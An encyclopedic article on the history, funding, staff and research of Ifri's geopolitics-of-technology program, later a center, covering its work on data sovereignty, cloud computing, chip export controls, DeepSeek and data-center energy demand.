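# Ifri's Geopolitics of Technology program: origins, staff and research agenda

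## Ifri and its work on technology before 2020

The Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri) is a private foreign-policy think tank in Paris. Since October 2020 it has had a permanent research program on the geopolitics of technology, now called the Center for Geopolitics of Technology. The program studies how states and large firms compete in areas such as semiconductors, data, artificial intelligence (AI) and satellites, and how that competition affects relations between countries. It is a small unit that inherited Ifri's donors, its publication formats, and an argument about European dependence that Ifri's director and two co-authors had set out in 2018.

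### The institute

Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri in 1979 and still chairs it. He had set up the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff in 1973. He built Ifri on an older institute, the Centre d'études de politique étrangère, which French universities and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had founded in 1935. Thomas Gomart has been director since 2015. His profile on the website of the World Policy Conference, an annual forum that de Montbrial also founded, lists digital issues among the subjects he has published on, along with Russia, think tanks and geopolitical risk.

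For most of its life Ifri was an association with public-utility status, which the French state grants to non-profit bodies that serve the general interest. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 70825*, from the legislature of 2007 to 2012, the deputy Philippe Folliot asked the prime minister to let Ifri become a foundation, arguing that this would give companies a stronger tax incentive to donate. The government replied that gifts to Ifri already enjoyed the tax advantages of French patronage law. Ifri became a foundation of public utility a decade later, by a decree that its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) dates to 16 November 2022. The official gazette published the decree on 18 November, according to Ifri's *Rapport annuel 2022* (2024). De Montbrial said the change was meant to consolidate the institute's independence and permanence.

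Ifri has about thirty permanent researchers in a dozen or so units. Some units cover a region (Russia and Eurasia, Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, the Americas, Franco-German relations), while others cover a theme such as security or energy and climate. Technology was a late addition to these themes. nonproliferation.eu's *French Institute of International Relations*, a profile written in 2018 or later, counts ten research units and names security, energy, space and migration as the cross-cutting subjects. It does not list digital technology separately, although several Ifri researchers were writing about it by then.

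### Who pays for it

Ifri reports annual operating revenue of €8 million, of which 83%, or roughly €6.6 million, comes from private contributions by companies, organizations and individuals. The annual reports for 2022 and 2025 are less precise, each putting private contributions at more than 70% of resources and mentioning a state subsidy. The number of partner companies and organizations has grown from more than 70 in 2024, by Ifri's count, to over 90 in 2026, according to Ifri's *Our Research Fellows*.

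Many of these donors have a stake in what a technology program writes. The 2025 list includes Google, the telecoms operator Orange, the IT services group Capgemini, the software firm Dassault Systèmes, the satellite operator Eutelsat and the defense groups Thales, Safran and MBDA. It also includes Helsing and Comand AI, two younger companies that sell AI to armed forces. Comand AI joined that year. Public donors include the French space agency, the computer science institute Inria and the prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security.

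The main concern is that an institute dependent on such gifts will learn which subjects to take up and which to avoid, more than that a donor will rewrite a paragraph. Donor companies also get access to researchers through the "Brief des experts", an online session in which a researcher talks for fifteen minutes and answers questions for another fifteen. In February 2025, the technology center's director held one on the global governance of AI. According to the 2022 report, a company may support either the institute's general activity or a particular research program, so a technology firm could in principle pay for research on technology.

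Ifri says that it "sets its own research agenda" in the description carried by russiancouncil.ru's *IFRI Blog*. On its page for supporters, it goes further and presents private money as the guarantee of its intellectual independence. The argument has some merit, because an institute with ninety partners can manage without one of them, and a French foreign-policy institute funded mainly by the state would face a different threat to its independence. But having many donors, while it protects Ifri from a single overbearing one, does little to protect it from an interest that many of them share, such as higher European spending on defense technology.

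Ifri's board adopted an ethics charter in December 2018. Under the charter, the institute defends no particular interest, and the board must rule on any funding whose size or origin might cast doubt on Ifri's independence. However, all three members of the ethics committee that applies the charter have other ties to Ifri. One sits on its board, another advises its president and the third belongs to its strategic council. The chairman of L'Oréal, one of Ifri's largest donors, also sits on the board.

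Outsiders cannot easily tell how far any of this shapes the research. Ifri's donor list and the one in the 2025 report name donors but do not give amounts or link donors to programs. They show that Google gives money to Ifri, but not how much or whether any of it reaches the technology researchers. Even a more detailed list could not show whether a study would have come out differently without those donors. Individual texts that name a sponsor are better evidence, and one of them dates from the start of Ifri's work on the subject.

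### How Ifri publishes

Ifri puts most of its research online for free, in French and English and sometimes in German or Russian. In 2025 it published more than 140 texts in four general formats, which differ mainly in length and in how closely they follow current events.

| Format | English label | Typical use | Technology unit's texts, 2022 | Technology unit's texts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
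| Études de l'Ifri | Ifri Studies | Long research report with a full argument | 6 | 4 |
| Notes de l'Ifri | Ifri Papers | Shorter paper on one policy question | 3 | 3 |
| Briefings de l'Ifri | Ifri Memos | Brief analysis of a current development | 3 | 3 |
| Éditoriaux de l'Ifri | Ifri Editorials | Quick comment on an event | 1 | 1 |

Ifri also publishes two older titles. *Politique étrangère*, a quarterly journal that dates from 1936, carries longer analysis and debate by Ifri researchers and outsiders. *Ramses*, a yearbook published since 1981, surveys the world economy and the strategies of the major powers. De Montbrial opens each volume with an essay on the year.

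Several centers also run their own numbered series. The Security Studies Center publishes *Focus stratégique*, on defense and military strategy, and *Proliferation Papers*, on nuclear matters. The Asia Center publishes *Asie.Visions*, and the Franco-German committee publishes the *Notes du Cerfa*.

The technology program appears never to have had such a series. Ifri's reports for 2022 and 2025 list none among the thematic collections, and the program's output in both years appeared in the general formats. Texts that did carry a series number belonged to other units' series. A 2022 paper on how China governs cyberspace came out in *Asie.Visions*, and a 2025 paper on Huawei and German telecoms networks came out in the *Notes du Cerfa*. Readers therefore cannot follow the program by subscribing to a series, and have to pick out its texts from everything else that Ifri publishes.

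Changes to Ifri's website have given some older texts a new label, which makes their format a little harder to identify. For example, the reference line of the 2018 study of data places it among the Études, as does the library catalogue European Sources Online, which lists it under Gomart, Nocetti and Tonon. But Ifri's *Europe* (2018), an older version of the web page, has "Notes de l'Ifri" in its heading, and the present site files the same study under "Papers", the English word for Notes. For anything published before the site's 2024 overhaul, the reference line is a safer guide to the format than the category above the title.

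### Data as a stake of international politics

European unease about American technology was several years old by 2018. In *L'Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?* ("Is Europe still a 'digital colony' of the United States?"), an article for *Politique étrangère*, Nocetti (2021) traces a turning point to 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Many European governments then called for laws to secure Europe's technological sovereignty, and Chancellor Angela Merkel proposed a "European internet" that would follow the borders of the passport-free Schengen area. New alliances also formed within the international bodies that govern the internet to oppose what the allies saw as American hegemony.

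Julien Nocetti, then a research fellow at Ifri, had already worked on the question with the institute's director. In *Europe*, published in July 2018, Gomart, Nocetti and Tonon (2018) asked whether Europe was a "subject or object in the geopolitics of data", that is, whether it influences the struggle over data or is only affected by it. They started from the view that data, which policy-makers had treated as a commercial and regulatory matter, had become an issue in international politics. For states, control of data is a matter of sovereignty and national security, while citizens have a democratic interest in it because the data is often about them, and companies make money from it. These aims conflict, for example, when a government demands access to messages on security grounds, which threatens both citizens' privacy and the business of the company that promised it.

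The study concentrated on data localization, or rules on where data must be stored. Since 2015, for instance, Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases on Russian soil. A state can most easily search, seize or protect data within its own territory. Gomart and colleagues called localization an essential part of a data policy but not the whole of it. For example, under the CLOUD Act of March 2018, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it holds, even if the server is in Europe. A rule on where servers are located does not determine who owns and runs them.

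On this basis, the study mapped the policies of the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil before turning to the European Union. Including Russia, India and Brazil widens the comparison beyond the two leading digital powers. India and Brazil, like Europe, rely heavily on American platforms, and both had to work out what they could demand of foreign firms as large markets without dominant platforms of their own.

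Europe's main answer was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which had begun to apply two months earlier. Gomart and colleagues judged it "more of a regulatory, even ethical, answer to a geopolitical challenge". Europe faced tension with Washington and a shift in the digital economy toward China, and it had responded with a law about the rights of individuals.

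This contrast is arguably too sharp. The GDPR binds any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it governs conduct in California and Shenzhen as well. To that extent, regulation is itself a form of power, and one that takes few resources to exercise. But regulation cannot create a European cloud provider or keep a foreign government from pressing its own firms for data. The disagreement is over whether Europe can keep setting terms for an industry it does not own. Gomart and colleagues doubted that rules alone would suffice, and the later program raised much the same doubt about 5G networks, cloud computing and AI.

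The study came out of a partnership between Ifri and Capgemini, as its web page discloses. Capgemini advises companies and governments on data and cloud systems, so it stands to gain when clients see data as strategic. It is also one of the eight major donors to the Ifri Foundation, the institute's endowment fund. These ties are a reason to read the study's framing with some care, but they are not evidence that Capgemini chose the conclusions. European governments had independently been voicing the same anxiety since 2013.

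The partner also had a role in the seminar that followed, Ifri's *Europe in data geopolitics*, which Gomart opened with Patrick Nicolet, Capgemini's chief technology officer. The other speakers were researchers. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, spoke on the prospect of a transatlantic "data war", and Alice Ekman, who led Ifri's work on China, spoke on Beijing's global strategy for data. Stefan Heumann of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung asked whether Europe could get beyond the GDPR to a policy of "data sovereignty". Nocetti spoke last, on whether AI would change Europe's ambitions for data. AI thus entered this strand of Ifri's work as an extension of the argument about data, because systems that learn from data make control over it more valuable.

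### AI and the idea of a military revolution

A second strand, focused on military rather than regulatory questions, began in the Security Studies Center. In October 2018 the center published a study by Jean-Christophe Noël on AI and the prospect of a military revolution in its *Focus stratégique* series. Noël, an associate research fellow, was a former fighter pilot who had retired from the French air force as a colonel in 2017. He had worked on doctrine at air force headquarters, then spent five years as an expert on politico-military affairs on the foreign ministry's planning staff.

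Historians and strategists reserve the term "military revolution" for changes so deep that forces organized in the old way can no longer stand up to those organized in the new one. New equipment alone seldom brings that about. In 1940 France had tanks as good as many of Germany's, but the German army had built its units, radio communications and command methods around fast armored attack. By the same standard, AI that sorts drone footage faster for an unchanged headquarters is an improvement, but a revolution would require armed forces to change who decides, how quickly, and with how many people.

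The two strands stayed in separate parts of the institute for some years, even after the technology program began. Ifri's next *Focus stratégique* study on the growing autonomy of weapons came out in May 2022. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde wrote it as a junior researcher at the Security Studies Center, and she took over the technology program two years later.

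## The program under Alice Pannier, 2020 to 2024

### The launch

On 10 November 2020, Ifri announced the new program, to be run by Alice Pannier, a political scientist who had joined its permanent staff the month before. Ifri wrote that technology, especially digital technology, now affected all human activity, and therefore international relations, and was changing how countries compete and cooperate. Pannier later gave a more practical reason in *Technological vulnerabilities that threaten the European Union's 'Open Strategic Autonomy'* (2023), an interview with the European Science-Media Hub, a European Parliament platform. She said French companies and policy makers increasingly wanted to know how world politics could affect business, as COVID-19 had disrupted supply chains and tension between the United States and China was growing.

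Her account helps explain what the program later published. A company that buys chips in Taiwan or sells software in China needs to know which government may block that trade, and when. Much of the program's work dealt with related questions about who supplies what to whom and which foreign rules apply.

Ifri also promised a "resolutely European approach" to critical technologies. This is a viewpoint more than a research method, but it changes which questions analysts ask. For example, an American analyst of export controls may mainly ask whether they slow China down, while a European one will also ask what they cost a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines.

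### Four themes

Ifri organized the work around the themes of power, sovereignty, governance and society. Research on power covered how new technologies shift power between states, how military and dual-use innovations contribute to that shift, and how international competition changes. Research on sovereignty covered the definition of critical technologies and infrastructure, industrial and innovation policy in strategic sectors, and the opportunities and risks of international supply chains.

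The governance theme covered ethical and legal questions, public-private partnerships, and dealings among companies, states, international organizations and users. It also included "GovTech", the market for digital services that private companies sell to public authorities. The society theme covered the political and social effects of innovation, including those on work, health, the climate and economic development.

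None of these themes is specific to one technology. The launch text listed AI alongside 5G, cybersecurity, robotics, semiconductors and space, and none of the six had its own research line. This suited a very small team, which could follow whichever technology governments were arguing about, but it also meant that nobody was assigned specifically to AI.

Ifri reworded the four themes slightly in its report for 2022. It no longer mentioned military and dual-use innovation under the theme of power, narrowed sovereignty to European technological sovereignty, and added environmental effects to the theme of society. Ifri kept the four themes after Pannier left and later replaced them with six research areas.

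### Pannier and her colleagues

Pannier studied European defense before she turned to technology. She graduated from King's College London and Panthéon-Sorbonne University, and wrote her doctorate in political science at Sciences Po in Paris under joint supervision with King's. After a postdoctoral position at IRSEM, the strategic research institute of the French armed forces ministry, she taught international relations and European studies from 2017 to 2020 as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. She had also been an associate research fellow at Ifri since 2019.

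Pannier at first continued her earlier work on security and defense. Ifri's *Rapport annuel 2021* (2024) lists her as both head of the technology program and a researcher in the Security Studies Center, and records an article on the revival of EU defense cooperation that she wrote with Lucie Béraud-Sudreau. A year later, Ifri described her fields as the geopolitics of new technologies, European strategies for quantum computing, cloud and software, industrial and research policy, and the EU's external relations.

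Pannier's 2021 paper for the Dutch parliament, *Dealing with the geopolitical consequences of technological developments*, described technology as both a cause and a consequence of geopolitical competition. For example, a government that fears a rival's progress may impose export controls on advanced chips. The rival then has a stronger reason to make its own, and if it succeeds, the first government has more to fear.

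Two months later, in *Europe in the Geopolitics of Technology*, Pannier (2021) discussed what the EU should do about this competition. She saw two challenges for Europe, digital authoritarianism and unrestrained big technology companies, and argued that Europe needed both internal policies and a foreign policy for technology. The EU and its members had made notable progress on internal policies over the previous three years, but the foreign policy was only beginning to appear.

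Pannier still saw a gap in March 2023, when she said in the interview with the European Science-Media Hub that the United States was very successful at leading "technology alliances", while the EU had many bilateral partnerships but led no comparable multilateral initiatives. She thought this was a missed opportunity, because Europe's positions on technological norms and on China's rise were less divisive than America's and often more attractive. However, they may be attractive partly because they require less of partners, and an alliance that required its members to give up Chinese equipment would lose some of that appeal. Pannier also pointed to obstacles inside the EU, such as member states' uneven screening of foreign investments.

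Mathilde Velliet joined the program as a research fellow in September 2021 and worked on American and Chinese technology policy, particularly export controls, industrial policy and economic diplomacy. She had already co-written with eight others an October 2020 study, listed on Ifri's *Technological Competition and Digital Sovereignty*, about the two countries' technology strategies and the problems these posed for European companies.

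In its reports for 2021 and 2022, Ifri listed only Pannier and Velliet as researchers on the program's team. Julien Nocetti, an associate shared with the Russia center, wrote a study of Europe and 5G in January 2022. Outside authors wrote much of the program's other work, including Paul Hérault on global supply chains, Sam Gilbert on the metaverse, and Pauline Weil and Niclas Poitiers on the EU's plan to subsidize chip production.

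### Public services, data and the cloud

One of the program's first two studies, *GovTech, The New Frontier in Digital Sovereignty* (2020), was published the day before the launch announcement. In it, Clément Tonon, who had co-written Ifri's 2018 study of data, argued that the pandemic had sharply expanded the GovTech market and shown the strategic importance of digital health, education technology and smart cities. American and Chinese suppliers had their governments' support at home and abroad, he wrote, and Europe could become a battleground for them without an industrial and political strategy of its own. He considered this a threat to European democracy as well as to the economy, because companies that deliver public services also affect what people think the state is for.

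At a 2021 debate recorded in World Policy Conference's *Session 18* (2021), Tonon said that when a government brings in a private company to carry out a policy, the policy becomes more efficient but the government loses some control over it. He added that the real debate was about how much control to keep, rather than about sovereignty.

This qualification somewhat weakens the study's title. A city that gives its traffic data to a French company also loses control, and careful contracts can limit that loss whatever the supplier's nationality. The sovereignty argument depends on the further premise that a foreign government could use the supplier for its own ends. This is easier to show for services such as hosting health records than for software such as a tennis court booking system.

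Pannier's July 2021 paper, *The Changing Landscape of European Cloud Computing*, covered the business of renting out storage and computing power in large data centers. Pannier (2021) put the share of European data hosted by non-European providers at 80% and examined three responses: the EU's plans, the French national strategy, and Gaia-X, a project that France and Germany had presented in 2020. Gaia-X was meant to give cloud providers common rules so that customers could compare and combine their services. The French strategy, announced in May 2021, allowed European companies to offer American cloud software under license if they met French security requirements.

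Pannier found the term "data sovereignty" hazy and used these projects to make it somewhat more concrete. In cloud computing, she wrote, it means at a minimum that Europe stores and processes data on its own territory and under its own law. It also means a market varied enough for customers to choose among suppliers and data protection regimes.

This is a modest standard, since it does not require European ownership. An American company can meet the condition on territory by building a data center in Frankfurt, but the CLOUD Act makes the condition on law harder to meet. Even with a free choice of supplier, Europe may remain dependent if most customers choose the American service because it is cheaper or better. Under this definition, Europe would be sovereign once it had a workable alternative, even if few people used it.

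The French strategy also gave some of Ifri's donors a commercial interest in the definition. Orange and Capgemini announced a venture with Microsoft in May 2021 to sell Microsoft's cloud services under French control. A standard based on law and location allows such a venture, while one based on wholly European technology would exclude it. Pannier's minimum is still a reasonable reading of what governments were doing at the time, and it does not depend on the donors' interest.

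The center returned to the legal problem in 2026 with Badaoui and Norodom's *Data (extra)territoriality*, which considered the CLOUD Act together with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. Badaoui and Norodom concluded that data localization alone could not protect Europe, much as Gomart and colleagues had in 2018. They also noted that states use localization for different purposes, from political control to protecting local industry or personal data.

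Besides addressing where data is stored, Badaoui and Norodom suggested policies to keep digital services running, make critical infrastructure more resilient, and spread Europe's technology partnerships among countries that share its values. Keeping services running is a separate problem from preventing surveillance, because strong encryption can stop a foreign authority from reading a hospital's files but cannot help if the provider switches off the hospital's account. Badaoui and Norodom also presented data sovereignty as a way to encourage innovation, particularly in AI.

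### What France counts as critical

Pannier described a similar dependence in *Critical Technologies and Industrial Capabilities*, a September 2022 paper for a European research group on the arms industry. She wrote that France had long supported technologies it considered strategic, first for defense and nuclear deterrence and then for national independence more broadly. The state funded research, supported industry and protected strategic companies from foreign takeovers. More recently it had adopted the term "critical technologies" and extended its plans to emerging and green technologies. Yet in cloud computing and many other digital fields, the government still relied largely on foreign providers, most of them from outside Europe.

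The state can therefore list a technology as critical in official documents without having much control over it. Adding technologies to the list does not increase that control, and may spread public money more thinly. Pannier also found that French policy was increasingly tied to that of the EU, partly because France had pushed for a larger European role in civilian and defense technology. This is a sensible course for a country that cannot finance a full range of chips, cloud services and quantum computers alone, but it makes French independence partly dependent on agreement with other member states.

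### American policy and its effects on Europe

Velliet mostly studied how American policy toward China affected third countries. Her first long study for the program, *Convince and Coerce* (February 2022), examined Washington's interference in technology trade between its allies and China. According to the summary on Ifri's *Technology* page, the tough policies of the Trump and Biden administrations greatly affected allies' choices of infrastructure, such as 5G networks and submarine cables. That October she wrote about Open RAN, a mobile network design with open connections between the parts, which lets operators mix equipment from several suppliers. The United States promoted it as an alternative to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Velliet examined the opportunities and risks for Europe, which has two large equipment makers, Nokia and Ericsson.

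*Digital Sovereignty: European Policies, American Dilemmas* (Velliet, 2023), published on 31 January, examined how policy makers in Washington saw European rules on privacy, competition and data. They often considered the rules protectionist and unfair to American companies. But their views had evolved, in part because Americans had become more aware of the big platforms' harmful effects and practices. Politicians who wanted to restrain Google or Meta at home had trouble condemning Brussels for trying to do the same, even though the companies are American and the fines go to Europe.

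In August 2023 Velliet wrote about American investment in Chinese technology, just after President Biden issued an executive order that required investors to notify the government of some deals and prohibited others. Velliet (2023) explained in *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology* that the order covered AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. It filled a gap in existing policy. Export controls stop certain goods, and investment screening can stop a Chinese company from buying an American one, but neither prevents an American fund from buying shares in a Chinese AI company.

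Velliet extended this work to Europe after Pannier had left. *Financer son rival* ("Funding a Rival"), published in July 2024, examined American and European investment in sensitive Chinese technologies (Velliet, 2024). The concern in both the United States and Europe was that this money could help China strengthen its armed forces. China has plenty of capital of its own, so the case for restrictions depends largely on what comes with foreign money, such as technical advice, business contacts and a reputation that helps a company hire. These benefits are hard to measure, so it is hard to decide which investments to stop.

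### The place of AI

AI was a minor subject in the program's output before 2024. It appears in none of the publication titles in the report for 2022 or on Ifri's *Center for Geopolitics of Technology* page for 2020, 2021 and December 2022 to February 2024. The program published more on 5G, data, the cloud and digital sovereignty. Its 2023 publications included a comparison of nine "digital middle powers", from Brazil to South Korea, and a paper on how European laboratories can protect sensitive research without closing themselves off.

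The most striking gap is that the program's lists contain no study devoted to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Pannier ran the program for almost all of the time between April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the act, and December 2023, when negotiators reached a political agreement on it. The titles and summaries in the lists also do not mention the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause serious accidents or escape human control.

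The program was more interested in AI than its titles suggest. In September 2021 Pannier took part in an Ifri debate on whether France and Europe had an AI strategy, with Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament who had written a report on the subject for the French government in 2018. The following month she published *Strategic Calculation*, a study of high-performance and quantum computing. It treated computing power as a strategic priority for Europe, partly because machine learning needs so much of it. With this study and the papers on the cloud and on investment in China, the program had covered several of the things AI developers depend on before it studied AI itself.

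Other parts of Ifri also worked on AI. A study of Russia's position in the AI race came out in December 2020, a month after the program's launch, but the program did not list it among its own publications. In 2021 the Security Studies Center held a debate on AI in the Russian armed forces and published work on cooperation between soldiers and machines. Ifri's *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2024) lists a book chapter by de Roucy-Rochegonde among the center's work for 2023, on whether autonomous weapons represent ethical as well as technical progress.

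## The center under Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, since 2024

### A director from arms control

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde took over from Pannier in February 2024. She came from Ifri's Security Studies Center, which she joined in 2019 according to an early Ifri biography, or in March 2020 according to her current Ifri page, *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde*. There she worked on arms control negotiations and on regulating lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and strike a target without direct human intervention. Before joining Ifri, she was a junior editor at the consultancy Roland Berger. She has a doctorate in political science and now also teaches the ethics of war and arms control at Sciences Po and Panthéon-Assas University.

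Eight months after taking over from Pannier, de Roucy-Rochegonde published a 342-page book, *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) ("War in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"). AI had been a minor subject under Pannier, but the center was now led by a specialist whose listed fields include AI governance and the military uses of AI.

### From program to center

Ifri most likely renamed the program a center between February and September 2024. The date is uncertain because Ifri now uses the new name for earlier years too. Its current biography, *Alice Pannier*, calls Pannier the former head of the "Center for Geopolitics of Technology", although the unit was called a program when she ran it. An older biography still has "program", and Ifri must have written it after she left because it gives February 2024 as the end of her term. The new name was in use by September 2024,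 when *Politique étrangère* published *De l'Ukraine à Gaza* (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde 2024), an article on AI in the two wars, and introduced de Roucy-Rochegonde as head of the "Centre Géopolitique des technologies".

The center was still small after its promotion. Ifri's staff list of 7 March 2025 had three researchers in the technology center and six in the Security Studies Center, whose defense research unit also had army and air force officers on secondment (Ifri, 2025). De Roucy-Rochegonde's title in the list was "responsable", the same as that of the people who ran Ifri's programs on the Americas and on Turkey and the Middle East. Most heads of centers had the title "directeur" or "directrice". Ifri was already calling her director in its English texts.

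### The team in late 2026

The three permanent researchers have not changed. De Roucy-Rochegonde covers AI, Velliet covers American technology policy and relations between the United States and China, and Paul Wohrer covers space. According to Ifri's *Paul Wohrer*, he spent six years at another Paris think tank, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, and came to Ifri in 2023, while Pannier was in charge, to build a space program within the unit.

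The center's three associates are Hugo Le Picard, Benjamin Pajot and Nocetti, whom it still shares with the Russia/Eurasia Center. Pajot, an associate since February 2024, studies power relations in cyberspace, digital diplomacy and the social effects of new technologies. He previously handled digital and cyber questions on the foreign ministry's policy planning staff, according to Ifri's *Benjamin Pajot*.

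With so few people, the center relies on outside authors and on other parts of Ifri. It published its paper on AI and electricity with the Center for Energy and Climate, its memo on Chinese chips with the Center for Asian Studies, and its memo on defense technology with the Security Studies Center.

### Six research areas

De Roucy-Rochegonde at first kept Pannier's four themes of power, sovereignty, governance and society. Ifri then added space as a fifth, which it said several of its centers would share. Ifri adopted the present agenda of six areas after 26 March 2025, the date of the latest publication listed on the web page with the old themes, and before the end of January 2026. Copies of the older page were still circulating in June 2026, which can make the change look more recent than it is.

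| Research area | What it covers | Technologies named in its description |
|---|---|---|
| European technological sovereignty | Innovation, outside dependencies, economic security | Cloud computing, semiconductors, critical raw materials, green technologies |
| Sino-American technological rivalry | Industrial policy, partial decoupling, pressure on allies | None in particular |
| Emerging technological powers and new partnerships | Strategies of India, the Gulf countries and "digital middle powers" | Submarine cables, data centers, telecoms networks |
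| Governance and transnational challenges | Regulation, standards, ethics, climate, aging | AI |
| Civil-military dual use | Relations between technology companies and the arms industry | AI, quantum technology, robotics |
| Space | Power, law and commerce in outer space | Space systems |

The old themes were abstract and not tied to any country or period, whereas most of the new areas name a place or a conflict. The description of the dual-use area, for example, begins with the war in Ukraine. The former "power" theme is now divided into three areas, on the Sino-American rivalry, emerging powers and dual use. "Society" no longer has its own heading. Climate change and population aging now come under governance, and the future of work, which the 2020 text mentioned, is no longer included.

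Space is the only topic with a research area to itself. AI appears in two of the descriptions, as something to regulate and as something that armies and companies both use. This division matches the director's interests, but the AI industry has no obvious place in it. The center has published studies of how a Chinese company trained a cheap model and of how much power a data center draws, and either could go under sovereignty, rivalry or governance.

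Ifri's work on digital geopolitics began in 2018 with data, a subject the center no longer mentions by name. It still covers the infrastructure that stores and carries data, with the cloud under sovereignty and data centers and cables under emerging powers. Cybersecurity is even less prominent. Ifri mentions it in the center's introduction, between 5G and robotics, but in none of the six descriptions.

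Other parts of Ifri have done some of that work. De Roucy-Rochegonde published a study of online influence operations in March 2021, when she was at the Security Studies Center, and the Asia Center published the 2022 paper on China's governance of cyberspace. Ifri also lists interviews from 2020 on Japan's cyber diplomacy and a 2017 talk on Russian information warfare. Most of this work is several years old, and no unit seems to have made cybersecurity its specialty.

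### Chips and export controls

The center's work on the Sino-American rivalry often covers how the two countries' policies will affect Europe. *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (Ebrahimi, 2024), published in October 2024, addresses the fear that subsidized Chinese factories would flood the world with cheap "mature-node" chips. These are older designs, with features of 28 nanometers and above, used in cars, tanks and washing machines. A shortage of them in 2021 and 2022 stopped car plants around the world.

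Arrian Ebrahimi concluded that China was withdrawing from the world market rather than flooding it, based mainly on the accounts of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Customers in China accounted for 47% of SMIC's sales in 2017 and just over 80% in 2023. Chinese chipmakers also spent less than the global average on new capacity and more on research. But as Chinese manufacturers buy at home, European and American chipmakers lose customers in China and have to sell elsewhere, which pushes prices down. Europe would suffer most, because nearly all of its chip industry makes mature-node products. A tariff on Chinese chips would do little about this. Ebrahimi suggested looking instead at imported goods that contain them, but said the idea needed more study.

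A rising domestic share does not prove that exports fell, since total sales were growing too. But SMIC's revenue would have had to grow more than two and a half times over those six years just to keep its foreign sales from falling, so the figures support the argument for SMIC. It is less certain that they hold for the rest of the industry. *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the Ifri memo used one company to represent all Chinese supply, and found no consensus among studies of the question. It also pointed to Ebrahimi's own caveat that everything depends on whether Chinese demand keeps growing.

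Velliet studied the American side. According to Ifri's summary, her January 2025 article in *International Politics* asks how a perceived change in the balance of power, namely China's technological catch-up, alters the rules on who may have access to technology. This reverses the question scholars of international relations often ask, which is how new technology changes the balance of power. Export controls that once served to stop the spread of weapons now also serve to preserve a technological lead.

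In 2026 the issue extended beyond chips and China. A US ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models alarmed US allies whose banks, law firms and government offices were rushing to adopt such software. Velliet told Bloomberg, in a remark that Ifri reproduces, that the decision "materializes a risk that had been on everyone's mind" outside the United States. She expected the French developer Mistral to benefit in the long run.

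### DeepSeek and the cost of AI

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as leading American models, and the company put its training cost at about $6 million. The American chipmaker Nvidia then lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion. Two months later, Pajot (2025), in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, argued that the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, was overdone. R1 was a clever optimization of known methods. It consists of many "expert" sub-models and activates only those needed for a query, which saves computing power. DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

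Pajot also doubted the $6 million cost figure, which left out salaries, earlier research and DeepSeek's own data centers. One specialist firm claimed that DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules barred from sale to China, and put the investment at $1.6 billion.

Which chips DeepSeek used matters for judging the export controls. Good engineering had got around the controls if the company managed with the weaker H800 chips, as it said, while smugglers had evaded them if it secretly had H100s. Pajot concluded that either case casts doubt on the policy. However, Pajot also acknowledged that a company with free access to the best chips might have built something better, so neither case shows that the controls had no effect.

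He drew the lesson for Europe that money and computing power do not decide the contest, and that open models give smaller developers a chance. He wanted European countries to pool their computing and research instead of copying the American belief that bigger is better. He also argued that large language models were reaching their limits, which now looks wrong given how far they have advanced since.

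Investors also sold energy stocks that January, on the theory that efficient models would need less electricity. *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand* (de Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard, 2025), published a month later, explains why this is doubtful. Between 2010 and 2018 the world's data centers did 550% more computing with only 6% more electricity. Much of the saving came from cooling, lighting and power supplies. In 2010 an average center drew 2.5 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers. By 2018 it drew 1.58, and it still did in 2023. Chips are still improving quickly, but cheaper computing leads people to use more of it, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox and that Pajot also expected.

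As a result, data centers' electricity consumption rose from about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year in the 2010s to 460 in 2022, including cryptocurrencies. De Roucy-Rochegonde and Adrien Buffard expected it to reach 1,000 to 2,000 TWh by 2030. They estimated that AI accounted for 10% of data centers' electricity use at the time and would account for around 20% by 2030. AI alone would then use 200 to 400 TWh in 2030, at least as much as all the world's data centers used annually until 2018.

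Other estimates are higher. The trade magazine DirectIndustry (2025) quoted Alexandre Theve of the Shift Project, a French energy and climate think tank, who put generative AI alone at 15% already and 35% in five years. The estimates probably differ so much because outsiders cannot easily separate AI from the other work in a shared data center.

Even at the high end of forecasts, de Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard regarded data centers as a modest part of the growth in world electricity demand, far behind air conditioning and the electrification of industry. The difficulty is their geographic concentration. More than half are in the United States, where they could use up to 13% of all electricity in 2030, compared with 4% in 2024. In Europe, operators look for cheap and plentiful power, which favors Scandinavia and France, or for customers and tax advantages, which favor Germany, Britain and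 Ireland. A country's power stations and grid connections therefore affect its position in AI, as do its chips and researchers.

### A military role for European space policy

Wohrer's work also deals with dependence, in this case on launchers and satellites. *The European Space Model* (Wohrer, 2025), published in March 2025, described sixty years of European space policy as resting on science, cooperation and trade. The American company SpaceX has since taken over much of the launch market, and satellite television, long the most profitable business for Europe's manufacturers, is in decline. Cooperation with Russia on launches collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine, which left Europe short of rockets in 2023. The United States was also becoming less reliable under President Trump. Science has held up best, but some missions depended on partners. Europe's Mars rover, which was due to launch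 on a Russian rocket, is still grounded.

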